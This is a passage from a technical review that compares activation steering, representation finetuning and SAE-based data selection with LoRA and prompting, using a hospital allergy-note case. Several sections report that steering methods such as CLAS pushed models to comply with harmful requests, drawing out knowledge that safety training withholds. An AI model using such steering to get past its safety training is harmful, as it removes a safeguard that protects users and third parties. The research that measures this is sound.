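Wu and other researchers at Stanford introduced representation finetuning (ReFT) in 2024. LoReFT, its low-rank version, trained 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA. On LLaMA-7B, it scored 80.2 percent on commonsense questions to LoRA's 74.7, but 42.6 percent on arithmetic to LoRA's 46.9. The researchers took LoRA's scores from earlier papers, so a better-tuned LoRA might have narrowed the gap on commonsense. They chose which layers and token positions to edit by hyperparameter search, not by analyzing the model.

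*LoFiT*, by Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), comes closer to localization. It first trains a scaling factor for every attention head and keeps the heads whose factors grow largest, then trains a fixed offset vector for the output of each of those heads. On tests of truthfulness and multi-step reasoning, it scored about as well as LoRA with 20 to 200 times fewer parameters. Tuning the selected heads also worked better than tuning the same number of random heads, so the choice of heads mattered. But LoFiT chooses the heads with a short training run on the task, much like the trial run in the previous section, without requiring any knowledge of what they do.

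Later tests gave mixed results on whether ReFT beats LoRA. In *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), ReFT beat LoRA on both models used for steering. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026), a variant called DiReFT beat LoRA on two of four models and lost on the other two. The two methods' averages across those four models were within half a point of each other.

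### AxBench and the strength of a plain prompt

AxBench tests whether a method can make a model bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into replies on unrelated subjects. It uses 500 concepts and two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 replies that contain it, and the Gemma models supplied 72 ordinary replies. Fine-tuning used only the 72 replies with the concept, while the other supervised methods used all 144.

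A language model then scored each steered reply from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it contains the concept, whether it follows the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

so a reply with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. For each concept, Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength on five instructions and tested it on five others. They tuned the hyperparameters of each method separately.

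A second test measures how well a method detects the concept in a text. It uses AUROC, the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the published results, averaged over the two layers tested in each model.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering, 2B model | Steering, 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.93 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
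| LoReFT | not tested | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | not tested | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of averages | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Wu and colleagues designed ReFT-r1, a rank-1 method, to detect concepts and steer the model with the same direction. The full fine-tuning results cover only 20 concepts because of the method's cost.

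LoReFT matched prompting on the smaller model, but prompting clearly beat every other method on the larger one, probably because a more capable model follows instructions better. Among the methods that work on activations, those that train an edit on example replies did best, except for a learned steering vector with no limit on its length, which scored close to zero.

The probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Hase and colleagues found a similar mismatch for facts, where the layer identified by patching was not the best layer to edit. The detection scores also somewhat overstate how well every method works. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.91, so much of the task can be done by recognizing vocabulary.

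### A partial rebuttal for sparse autoencoders

AxBench took its concepts from the labels of SAE features, which should have favoured SAEs. But a language model wrote those labels, and Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels may partly explain SAEs' weak result. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this by labelling the features of Gemma-2-9B with human data.

They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where writers tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". For each SAE feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and predicted a tag whenever that share passed a threshold. They scored each feature-tag pair with a version of F1 that does not depend on how common the tag is. After removing tags with fewer than 50 posts and features that seemed to have little effect on the output, they kept the 50 best pairs. They then chose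 a strength for each pair from 20 values by judging the replies to 20 instructions.

With this much supervision, features from several forums steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where LoRA scored roughly 0.6 on this model. Prompting was still better. The researchers did not manage to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with SAEs.

The match with LoRA is weaker than it sounds because LoRA was not tested on the new concepts, the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting scored higher on these tags than on the old labels, which suggests that the tags are easier, so LoRA might have scored higher on them too.

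The selection also favours SAEs, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the pairs that matched best, whereas Wu and colleagues had to find a feature for every concept on their list. Wu and colleagues also used labelled examples to find the best feature for each concept, which raised detection from 0.70 to 0.92 but made steering slightly worse. A hospital team that needs a feature for drug allergies is in the same position as Wu and colleagues, since it cannot switch to another concept if the SAE has no good feature for this one.

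Jørgensen and Hansen also say that they depart from AxBench by choosing a separate strength for each feature. But Wu and colleagues say that they chose a separate strength for each concept in AxBench, so this choice probably explains little of the improvement.

The result does show that human labels can be used to find features that affect the output, but the effect may not be useful. When a feature for alcohol was turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. Jørgensen and Hansen describe this kind of steering as controlled damage to the model, and see more use for it in research than in products.

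### Steering against LoRA with ten examples

Hsu and colleagues propose a method, CLAS, that keeps a direction from a probe but learns how strongly to apply it. The activation becomes

h + (c·[h, 1])d

where d is the fixed direction and [h, 1] is the activation with a 1 added at the end. The learned vector c turns each activation into a strength, so the push can differ between tokens and layers. In one test, CLAS made one field of a structured output more negative and another more positive while copying a third almost exactly. A fixed strength could not do this.

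The main experiment has 11 tasks, including writing C++, translating, summarising and refusing toxic requests. The prompts do not mention the desired behaviour. CLAS gets its direction from 50 to 200 labelled prompts and learns c from ten example answers. LoRA and ReFT get only the ten answers. Both have rank 1, and LoRA trains only the last matrix of the feed-forward block in each layer.

The table gives accuracy over all 11 tasks, averaged over four models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and calculated from the published results.

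| Example answers | CLAS (%) | LoRA, rank 1 (%) | ReFT, rank 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79.3 | 68.8 | 68.3 |
| 100 | 82.7 | 85.0 | 82.3 |
| 450 | 83.9 | 81.2 | 82.4 |

With ten answers, CLAS leads LoRA by 10.5 points. Much of that lead comes from one task, getting the model to comply with harmful requests, on which LoRA and ReFT scored between 0 and 2 percent. Without that task, the lead is 3.6 points. Hsu and colleagues also tried LoRA at ranks 4 and 8. With the best of the three ranks for each model, LoRA averages 79.3 percent on the remaining ten tasks and CLAS averages 79.1 percent. Choosing ranks by their test scores favours LoRA a little, but a team that tried three ranks on validation data could still expect to close most of the reported gap.

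LoRA's learning rate was 3 × 10⁻³ at rank 1 and 10⁻³ at the higher ranks. The published scores use these same rates for every task, so they do not show what tuning the rate separately for each task would have achieved. LoRA's average fell by almost four points when the number of answers rose from 100 to 450, which suggests that the rate did not suit every case, since this should not happen to a well-tuned method.

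Hsu and colleagues also measured how much each method weakened the model's other abilities. They trained each method on one target and retested the model on all 11 tasks, this time with prompts that describe each task. The table shows the average change in points from the original model, again over four models.

| Target | CLAS | Fixed-strength steering | LoRA | ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step mathematics | −3.1 | −8.0 | −3.0 | −6.9 |
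| Refusing toxic requests | −13.4 | −5.4 | −19.6 | −27.3 |
| Complying with harmful requests | −8.7 | −2.4 | −58.9 | −53.0 |

For mathematics, the target closest to ordinary domain work, CLAS and LoRA lose about the same number of points. On the last target, LoRA lost 59 points and had a success rate near 1 percent, which suggests that training broke the model. A lower learning rate or earlier stopping might have prevented this.

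### Steering without losing track of the prompt

Steering can also do serious damage. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, looked for the cause in attention. In an attention head, each token has a query vector, which the head compares with the key vectors of the tokens before it to decide where to look. Some methods steer by adding a vector λr to the query. This changes the score of token j by

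λ(r·k_j)/√d′

where k_j is the token's key and d′ is the length of the vectors. If every score changed by the same amount, attention would stay the same. In practice some scores change more than others, and the head looks away from the few tokens that matter. In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80 percent of the attention.

One of their examples resembles the hospital's problem. When they steered a model towards power-seeking language and gave it a school mathematics question, it replied that the cost of a pizza was not provided, although the prompt stated it. Steering the hospital's model towards a better style of note could similarly make it omit allergies more often.

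Their method, SKOP, compares the keys of important and unimportant tokens on 4,000 ordinary examples and finds the main directions in which they differ. It then removes those directions from r in the 20% of heads most at risk. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, and its last column gives the average score on four tests of instruction following, science, common sense and mathematics.

| Method | Truthfulness score | Other abilities (%) |
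|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.1 | 59.6 |
| LoRA | 55.4 | 34.2 |
| Ordinary query steering | 66.1 | 26.6 |
| SKOP | 65.9 | 55.5 |

SKOP kept nearly all of the steering effect and most of the model's other abilities. Under ordinary query steering, the model lost more than half of its score, which is a strong counterexample to Ostermann and colleagues' rating of steering methods as specific, meaning that they leave unrelated behaviour mostly alone. SKOP reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In texts of 8,000 tokens, the original model found a planted fact 98.3 percent of the time, compared with 92.1 percent for SKOP and 81.7 percent for ordinary query steering.

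The comparison with LoRA is less informative. Luo and colleagues searched over λ on each task for steering, but used one standard configuration for LoRA, with rank 16 on the query and key matrices only. They say that their comparison with fine-tuning is not exhaustive. SKOP also had the 4,000 ordinary examples to help protect other abilities, and some of these came from the mathematics dataset used in the test. A developer could give LoRA similar help by mixing ordinary examples into its training data. LoRA's mathematics score fell from 75.2 to 29.0 percent, while the tuned LoRA that Ashkboos and colleagues trained on financial headlines lost no general ability. The tasks differ, but such a large drop suggests that better settings were available.

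### Turning a steering vector into a weight edit

Steering has a practical drawback in that the software has to alter activations every time the model runs. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, avoid this by using the steering vector to change the weights once, without training. For a component with weight matrix W and steering vector v, they compute

g = cos(v, Wμ)

where μ is the component's average input. A positive g means that the component already pushes the model towards the trait. They then add a rank-1 matrix to W, with strength

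λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − t, 0)/s

and choose the constants t and s by a small search on validation data. With t = 0.2 and s = 0.3, a component with g = 0.35 gets a strength of 0.5, and one with g = −0.1 stays unchanged.

Steer2Edit tests its edits on refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, and shorter reasoning. At equal performance on other tasks, the edits beat the best steering baseline by 17.2, 9.8 and 12.2 percent. On Qwen3-4B-Thinking, shorter reasoning came with lower accuracy. Steer2Edit cut the average reasoning to 3,467 tokens with 79.0 percent accuracy, while a version of the edit that used a different input direction needed 5,351 tokens but reached 88.0 percent.

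Sun and colleagues also trained the models on the examples of the desired trait from the small set they had used to derive the steering vectors. Full fine-tuning moved the models towards the trait but often damaged other abilities. Rank-1 LoRA on all the attention and feed-forward matrices had almost no effect, which they attributed to its limited capacity.

That explanation is doubtful. Hsu and colleagues raised average accuracy from 23 to 69 percent with rank-1 LoRA trained on ten answers and applied to far fewer matrices. Their tasks and models were different, but rank 1 is evidently enough to change a model's behaviour a great deal. Too low a learning rate or too few training steps could be a better explanation.

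None of these three low-data studies tested LoRA as a practitioner would probably use it, on all weight matrices and with a rank above 1. Hsu and colleagues trained one matrix per layer, Luo and colleagues trained two types of attention matrix, and Sun and colleagues trained all the matrices but only at rank 1.

### Eliciting a behaviour and teaching new knowledge

A model may have an ability it doesn't use by default. Getting the model to use it is called eliciting, which is a different problem from teaching the model facts or skills it lacks. One way to tell the two apart is to ask for the behaviour in the prompt. If the model succeeds, it already had the ability.

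By this test, nearly all of the tasks in the study by Hsu and colleagues are elicitation tasks. Qwen2.5-7B solved 1 percent of the programming problems in C++ when the prompt did not mention the language, 70 percent when the prompt asked for it, and 66 percent with CLAS and no request. Over ten tasks, the model averaged 86.8 percent with the plain request and 86.3 percent with CLAS.

The exception is compliance with harmful requests, where asking raised no model above 13 percent and CLAS reached between 65 and 88 percent. CLAS is still eliciting knowledge the model already has, which safety training keeps it from sharing. Asking was less effective for the smallest model, which has one billion parameters. It averaged 55.9 percent on the ten tasks, while training with ReFT averaged 65.1. Ten examples are far too few to teach a model French or Chinese, so even here the training was probably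 bringing out abilities the model already had.

The other benchmarks also do not test whether a method can give a model domain knowledge it lacks. AxBench and its rebuttal test whether a model will mention a topic it already knows about, while SKOP and Steer2Edit target truthfulness, attitudes, refusals and shorter reasoning. The arithmetic test in the original ReFT work is perhaps the closest to teaching a skill, and LoRA outperformed ReFT on it.

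The hospital group needs to elicit an ability its model already has and also to add new knowledge. The model can presumably report an allergy when asked, so the first fix to try for the omissions is a prompt line that asks for every allergy. If that isn't enough, a small learned edit is a reasonable candidate to compare with a well-tuned LoRA. The clinics' own list of allergy codes is new knowledge. A fixed steering vector adds the same thing whether the patient mentions penicillin or latex, so it cannot supply a different code for each. A learned edit can vary with the allergy, but these experiments do not show how many allergy-code pairs it could store. The team would do better to put the list in the prompt or fine-tune on it.

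### How much of the gain comes from interpretation

CLAS makes it possible to separate the contribution of interpretation from that of training. Its formula is the same as rank-1 LoReFT with R fixed to the probe's direction, because any choice of W and b in LoReFT corresponds to some c in CLAS. Unlike CLAS, LoReFT also learns the direction. Hsu and colleagues replaced the probe's direction with a random one and trained c as before.

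Without steering or a request, the four models averaged 23 percent over the 11 tasks. CLAS reached 62 percent with a random direction and 79 percent with the probe's direction. So about 39 points of the 56-point gain came from training a small module with a random direction, and the other 17 depended on using the probe's direction.

Those 17 points come mostly from five tasks: general instruction following, elaborate vocabulary, positive sentiment, short summaries and compliance with harmful requests. For vocabulary, the probe's direction raised accuracy by 70 points and the random one by 7. On the other six tasks, including mathematics, programming and translation, the random direction came within two points of the probe's or beat it. Domain work usually resembles these six tasks more than the first five.

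Even the 17-point gain is not due to interpretation alone, because the probe also used up to 200 labelled prompts that the random direction did not use. Labels are cheaper than written answers, so labelling prompts for a probe can be a sensible use of a small budget. But the advantage seems to disappear quickly, since LoRA was ahead of CLAS at 100 written answers.

SKOP offers clearer evidence that analyzing the model can help. As a control, Luo and colleagues shortened the steering vectors in the risky heads by as much as SKOP does, but without removing any particular direction. Truthfulness scores were almost the same, at 64.5 in the control and 64.1 with SKOP. Accuracy on common sense and mathematics was 36.4 percent in the control and 62.6 percent with SKOP, so the gain came from removing the right directions rather than from weakening the steering. Interpretation helped limit damage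 caused by steering, which a team using a prompt or a well-tuned LoRA may not have to repair.

A direction taken from a probe can also detect the concept it steers, which a trained direction mostly can't do. Hsu and colleagues tested how well each method's direction does this. Averaged over layers, the probe's direction was right 93 to 97 percent of the time, depending on the model, and LoRA's was right 70 to 74 percent of the time, only a few points better than a random direction. The hospital team could therefore have a reason to compute an allergy direction to flag omissions, even if LoRA fixes the notes just as well.

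## Choosing training data by the model's internal features

The methods so far are alternatives to adding data, but a team can also use the model's internal features to get more from the data it adds. More clinic notes help, at least up to a few thousand, but each one takes clinicians' time. The model's features could help the hospital team decide which consultations to send to clinicians, which existing notes to drop as repetitive, and which kinds of case to write from scratch. A later section covers how developers trace an unwanted behaviour back to the training examples behind it.

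### From activations to a chosen set

Suppose the hospital has 20,000 old transcripts without notes and can pay clinicians to write notes for 200 of them. The team runs each transcript through a model and passes the activations at one middle layer through an SAE. For each feature, the team takes the average or highest strength over all tokens, which gives one list of feature strengths, z, for each transcript.

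Next it needs a score. Bhattacharyya, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FineScope*, start from about ten seed examples of the target domain and score each candidate x by its closest match among the seeds t:

s(x) = max cos(z(x), z(t))

The hospital's seeds could be ten transcripts where the model left out an allergy. With three features, for drug allergies, passing remarks and appointments, one seed might have z = (3, 4, 0). A candidate with z = (4, 3, 0) then scores 24/25 = 0.96, and one with z = (0, 3, 4) scores 12/25 = 0.48. The team scores all 20,000 transcripts and sends the 200 with the highest scores to the clinicians.

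The same procedure works with the raw activations or with an ordinary text embedding, a vector that a separate model computes to represent a text's meaning. The SAE is worth using only if it picks better examples than these alternatives and random selection do.

### Which problems to train on, and in what order

In *Teach the Way It Thinks* (May 2026, since revised), Jing, Dai and colleagues present SAERL, a method that uses SAE features to choose, order and batch training examples for reinforcement learning on mathematics with the GRPO algorithm. Here, the model writes eight answers to each problem, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

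To select problems, the researchers have a small model attempt all 103,022 in the dataset. They compute the gradient at each token of its answers and measure how far it points along each SAE feature's direction. For each problem this gives a list g of 256 numbers, which estimates how much training on the problem would change each feature. The length of g measures the strength of the training signal. The researchers go through the problems from strongest to weakest and keep one only if

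max cos(g, g′) < τ

where g′ runs over the problems already kept and τ is a threshold. If two problems would change the same features, only the stronger one stays. They then add back every problem that the small model always failed, since a better model may learn from it. This leaves 44,510 problems, about 43 percent of the total.

The ordering uses activations instead of gradients. The method sorts the problems into ten clusters by their SAE features and a few simple properties such as length. A regression trained on 3,000 problems with difficulty labels predicts how hard the others are. Training rotates through the clusters, using the problems in each from easy to hard. Each batch starts as 128 problems from a single cluster, then swaps its last eight with a batch from another cluster. Swapping eight worked better than swapping none or 32.

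The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests after 900 training steps.

| Method | 1.5B model (%) | 7B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on all the data | 49.5 | 60.0 |
| Best rival method | 50.6 | 61.4 |
| SAERL | 52.6 | 61.9 |

On the smaller model, the best competing method orders problems by the dataset's own difficulty labels. On the larger one, it schedules them by the angles between hidden states, so it also uses the model's internals but needs no SAE. SAERL also trained faster, taking an average of 310 steps to reach a target accuracy on the 1.5B model, 42 percent fewer than plain GRPO's 537, and 223 steps instead of 313 on the 7B model. The target for each test was the lowest final score of any method in the comparison.

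Part of the 3.1-point gain on the 1.5B model comes from the scoring of AIME24, which has only 30 problems. A problem counted as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded. SAERL solved two more problems than plain GRPO, which adds 1.1 points to the average. When AIME24 is scored by average accuracy, like the other tests, the overall gain is 2.2 points.

Their ablation on the 1.5B model separates the parts of the method:

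| Parts used | Accuracy (%) | Steps to target |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | 49.5 | 600 |
| Batching | 49.8 | 590 |
| Ordering | 50.9 | 610 |
| Ordering and batching | 52.5 | 437 |
| Selection | 52.4 | 427 |
| All three | 52.6 | 333 |

Selection alone gives nearly the same final accuracy as using selection, ordering and batching together, and so do ordering and batching without selection. Using all three mainly saves training time.

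Jing and colleagues also tested whether the SAE was necessary. Selecting data by the gradients of the raw hidden states reached 50.8 percent, 1.6 points less than with SAE features. Ordering and batching by raw activations reached 50.3 percent, 2.2 points less. This is good evidence that the SAE improved on the activations it was trained on.

The evidence for selection itself is weaker because the study doesn't compare against a random subset of the same size. In 900 steps, the model goes through the full dataset 1.1 times but the selected set 2.6 times, so some of the benefit may come from repetition. SAERL also drops every problem that the small model solved eight times out of eight, and anyone can find those problems by counting correct answers. However, dropping them probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because the rival method LearnAlign also uses success rates and reached only 49.9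 percent. The researchers list one learning rate, 10⁻⁶, and report no separate search for each method.

### Selected examples against random ones

Swift and Psounis (2026), in *Follow the Features*, did compare their selection with a random one, using a budget of just 100 training examples. Their method, published in November, looks for the features that a dataset expresses most strongly and consistently. The importance of a feature is

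μ‖w‖/H

where μ is its average strength over the dataset, ‖w‖ is the length of its direction in the SAE's decoder, and H measures how much its strength varies when it is active. A feature with μ = 2, ‖w‖ = 1 and H = 0.5 scores 4, and one that varies twice as much scores 2. The researchers take the top five features and replace the fifth with a random one for variety. They then pick the 100 examples in which these features are strongest at the last token.

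The experiments compared the method with two established ones, GRAPE and S2L, by fine-tuning two 8B models with LoRA. GRAPE selects examples to which the model already assigns high probability. S2L selects examples based on how a small model's error on them changes during training. In the table, the win rate is how often a judge model rated the fine-tuned model's answer above GPT-4's, and the benchmark score is the average of six standard tests.

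| Training data | Llama 3.1: win rate (%) | Llama 3.1: benchmarks (%) | Qwen 3: win rate (%) | Qwen 3: benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 0.31 | 26.85 | 12.16 | 42.58 |
| 100 random | 0.00 | 24.13 | 12.00 | 40.80 |
| 100 by GRAPE | 0.28 | 23.85 | 15.60 | 41.10 |
| 100 by S2L | 0.55 | 23.99 | 14.77 | 41.07 |
| 100 by features | 0.95 | 23.70 | 13.66 | 41.17 |

Swift and Psounis combine the two scores with a harmonic mean. By that measure, their method came first on Llama and third on Qwen, where it beat training on all the data by 1.59 points. Training on all the data gave the highest benchmark score on both models.

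The Llama result is weak evidence. The win rates come from 300 questions, so 0.95 percent is about three wins, and training on the selected examples gave slightly worse benchmark scores than training on random ones. Training was also very short, since one pass over 100 examples in batches of at least 32 gives at most four updates.

It is also unclear what the chosen features represent. The same four features ranked highest for both datasets. Their public labels include "possessive 's" and "numbers after quotes", but one feature has no label and three have no example texts to check. A team could hardly use these features to understand or correct the selection.

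The advantage over random selection shrank with more data and then reversed. In tests on a 3B model, the combined score at 100 examples was 4.18 with feature-based selection and 2.77 with random selection. The scores were 2.87 and 2.82 at 1,000 examples, and 3.82 and 4.42 at 10,000. Swift and Psounis suspect that replacing a fifth of the features at random does more harm in the larger sets, where they use up to 200 features.

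*H-MSAE* (Cui, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Ivison and colleagues as evidence that sophisticated data selection methods do not always beat random selection at larger scale. In the paper's own tests, a method called ZIP did worse than random selection on all three model sizes.

H-MSAE beats random selection when choosing 50,000 conversations from a pool of 939,000. The researchers compute one embedding per conversation with Qwen3-8B, then train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on these embeddings to find concepts at three levels of detail. They add conversations to cover as many concepts as possible, and each further conversation on the same concept counts for less. If the returns follow a square root, the first conversation on a concept adds 1 and the second adds 0.41. They also favour conversations that a separate model rates highly, and use quotas to control conversation length.

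| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B (%) | Qwen3-4B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 939,000 | 44.7 | 57.2 | 56.5 |
| 50,000 random | 43.3 | 55.5 | 57.3 |
| 50,000 by the best rival | 45.3 | 57.4 | 60.6 |
| 50,000 by H-MSAE | 46.3 | 58.2 | 61.6 |

The lead over random selection is 2.6 to 4.3 points. The largest gap, on the 8B model, may partly reflect a bad training run on the random data. The 8B model trained on random data scored 66.7 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while the models trained on the other 50,000-example sets scored about 78. Even the 4B model trained on random data scored 71.7.

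Some of the lead also comes from the quality ratings and length quotas. On the 1.7B model, H-MSAE scored 46.8 percent in a separate ablation, and 45.1 without the ratings and quotas. Random selection scored 43.3 in the main experiment. The training settings may differ slightly between the two experiments, but concept coverage seems to account for roughly half of the gain. Every variant in the ablation keeps the SAE, so the results don't show whether covering clusters of the original embeddings would have worked as well.

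### Features against ordinary text embeddings

*FineScope* makes the most direct comparison with text embeddings, and its task is closest to domain adaptation. Bhattacharyya and colleagues selected about 2,100 to 2,400 examples for each of three domains (science and technology, social sciences, and humanities) from a large mixed collection of instructions. They used these examples to prune the model, removing about 30 percent of its parameters while keeping the blocks that mattered most for the domain. Then they fine-tuned the smaller model with LoRA on answers generated by the original model.

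The table shows accuracy for LLaMA-3.1-8B on the relevant parts of MMLU.

| Model | Training data | Social sciences (%) | Humanities (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 49.6 | 49.3 |
| Original | selected | 51.7 | 51.5 |
| Pruned | none | 31.3 | 33.6 |
| Pruned | random | 30.9 | 33.7 |
| Pruned | Alpaca, a general instruction set | 40.2 | 39.8 |
| Pruned | the whole collection | 39.9 | 40.9 |
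| Pruned | selected | 41.1 | 41.2 |

For the pruned model, the selected data beat Alpaca by 0.9 and 1.4 points, and beat the whole collection by 1.2 and 0.3 points. The gain in programming was much larger. After training on 1,200 selected examples, the pruned model scored 0.49 on HumanEval, a set of coding problems, compared with 0.30 for the whole collection and 0.25 for Alpaca. Without pruning, selection raised LLaMA-3.1's scores by about two points but did not improve Vicuna, an older model, in social sciences or humanities.

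The random-data control is unreliable because the researchers may never have trained its models. The paper's text describes these models as fine-tuned, but a table of coding results marks them as untuned, and they scored almost the same as pruned models with no training.

The comparison with embeddings is clearer. The next table averages the unpruned models' published scores across the three domains. The sentence embedding comes from a model that is newer than BERT and was built to compare the meanings of texts.

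| Basis for selection | Vicuna (%) | MathCoder-CL (%) | LLaMA-3.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT embedding | 33.6 | 29.5 | 48.8 |
| Sentence embedding | 35.0 | 30.6 | 49.5 |
| SAE on the largest activations | 33.0 | 28.4 | 47.4 |
| SAE on the most input-sensitive activations | 38.7 | 33.2 | 50.7 |

Selecting data with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) beat selecting it with sentence embeddings by 1.2 to 3.7 points, and by 0.6 to 1.3 points after pruning. To save compute, the researchers trained each SAE on only 128 of the numbers in an activation, and the result depended on which 128 they chose. Selection was worse than with BERT when they chose the largest numbers, and better than with the embeddings only when they chose the numbers that respond most to changes in the input. They report no spread over repeated runs, so the smaller differences could be noise.

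None of the four selection studies ran all three controls. The table shows SAE-based selection's lead where a study included a matched test.

| Study | Random examples | Text embeddings | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jing and colleagues | none | none | +1.6 and +2.2 points |
| Swift and Psounis | +1.8 and +2.0 (combined score, 100 examples) | none | none |
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | unclear | +0.6 to +3.7 points | none |
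| Cui and colleagues | +2.6 to +4.3 points | none | none |

### Writing examples for missing features

Selection can't help if the pool has no suitable examples. The hospital's transcripts may include hundreds of penicillin allergies but none where a parent reports a child's allergy over the phone. *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, February 2026) describes a method for finding such gaps and generating examples to fill them.

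The method compares two sets of text, a small starting set and a larger "anchor" set that represents the target task. For each SAE feature, GPT-4o mini reads the ten passages that activate it most, describes what they have in common, and judges whether the feature is relevant to the task. A relevant feature counts as missing if it is active somewhere in the anchor set but nowhere in the starting set. On the task of detecting toxic messages, the method found 214 missing features, including one for questions about robbery and one for cheating in exams.

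A language model then writes several texts for each missing feature, based on the feature's description. The SAE measures how strongly each text activates the feature, and the researchers choose one strong and one weak example. They show this pair to the language model when asking for more texts, which makes the new texts more likely to express the feature. They keep the new texts that activate it strongly enough.

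Li and colleagues compared their method with seven other ways of generating data, using the same number of examples and training settings. The next best method on two of the tasks was SynAlign, which spreads examples out in an ordinary embedding space. On detecting toxic messages, their method scored 62.6 on a measure that combines precision and recall over all thresholds, and SynAlign scored 58.8. Both results varied by about four points between runs, so this lead is uncertain. On following instructions, their method had a win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for answer length, of 20.3 percent, compared with 11.3 percent for SynAlign.

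They also kept the number of new examples at 200 and varied how many of the missing features the examples covered. Performance on toxic messages rose with coverage, so the benefit did not come only from having more text.

Their theoretical case for SAE features over clusters of embeddings is less convincing. They define coverage as the share of relevant SAE features that the data activates, so their proof that SAEs measure coverage exactly while clusters only approximate it follows from the definition. A better test would be to have a language model read the anchor set, list the topics missing from the starting set and write examples for them, without using an SAE. If this worked as well as the SAE method, the hospital team could skip the SAE and ask a model which kinds of allergy report its notes lack.

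Li and colleagues acknowledge that features from a single layer may not capture complex reasoning, and their early results on mathematics and programming reflect this. Detecting an allergy in a transcript is probably closer to the tasks on which the method worked than to mathematics or programming, but composing a full note might not be.

### Costs and transfer to another model

A domain team may not need to train an SAE. Swift and Psounis used a public one for Google's Gemma 3, and public SAEs now exist for several Qwen models too. Jing and colleagues began before the Qwen SAEs were available and trained two of their own, which took 468 GPU hours. Their compute comparison leaves out this training. It lists 32.6 GPU hours for selection with SAERL, 61.7 with LearnAlign and 277.4 with CROPI, another gradient-based method. A team that can use an existing SAE would therefore need less compute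 with SAERL than with either rival, but a team that had to train both SAEs would need more.

Training an SAE can also be quick. Cui and colleagues trained theirs and applied it to the whole pool in just over five minutes, because it processes one vector per conversation instead of one per token. Their full selection took 7 hours and 22 minutes on a single GPU, mostly to compute the embeddings and quality ratings. The best competing method, which uses a language model to tag every conversation, took 36.5 hours.

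The model that supplies the features can be smaller than the one the team trains. SAERL's gain on the 7B model came from data that Jing and colleagues selected and ordered using models of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters. Swift and Psounis replaced their 12-billion-parameter model with one of 270 million and kept most of the improvement in the combined score, although the difference is less than one question out of 300.

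Features also transfer between model families, with mixed results. When Jing and colleagues ordered the data with an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B, their Qwen model reached 50.4 percent, compared with 52.5 percent with an SAE for a Qwen model and 49.5 percent with plain GRPO. On toxic messages, however, Li and colleagues found that a Qwen model learned more from examples based on Llama's features than from examples based on its own. A hospital could therefore select data with a small public model and its SAE even if no SAE exists for the model it plans to train.

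None of these studies used clinical text, and a general SAE may have no good feature for drug allergies. The hospital could also search the transcripts for words such as "allergic" and "reaction" with very little effort. The team can compare the options on notes it already has, before paying for new ones. It would train a model on each of four sets of 200 notes, chosen by SAE features, by sentence embeddings, by the word search and at random. Each set would get several seeds and its own learning-rate search, and the team would count the missed allergies on fresh consultations. With so few notes, a difference of a point or two would not justify setting up an SAE.

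## Reading and correcting answers from activations, with a clinical case study

The hospital team could also use the model's internals after training, to check each draft note. A probe can estimate the probability that the patient reported an allergy:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation at one layer, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The team fits w and b to transcripts that clinicians have labelled. If w·h + b is 2, for example, p is 0.88. When p is high but the draft mentions no allergy, the software alerts a clinician.

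Such a probe takes little compute because it adds one short calculation to a run the hospital needs anyway. The usual alternatives are a word search, a classifier trained on the text itself, or a second prompt that asks the model whether the patient has an allergy.

### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary probes

An SAE might improve probes. If one of its features already represents drug allergies, a classifier should need few examples to find it and be less likely to learn irrelevant details. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline made the front page. It used Gemma-2-9B with its public SAEs and repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B.

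Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five kinds of classifier on the raw activations, from logistic regression to a small neural network, each with ten hyperparameter settings.

To imitate what a practitioner would do, the researchers picked the method with the best validation score for each dataset and recorded its test score. They did this once with only the ordinary probes and once with the SAE probes added. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

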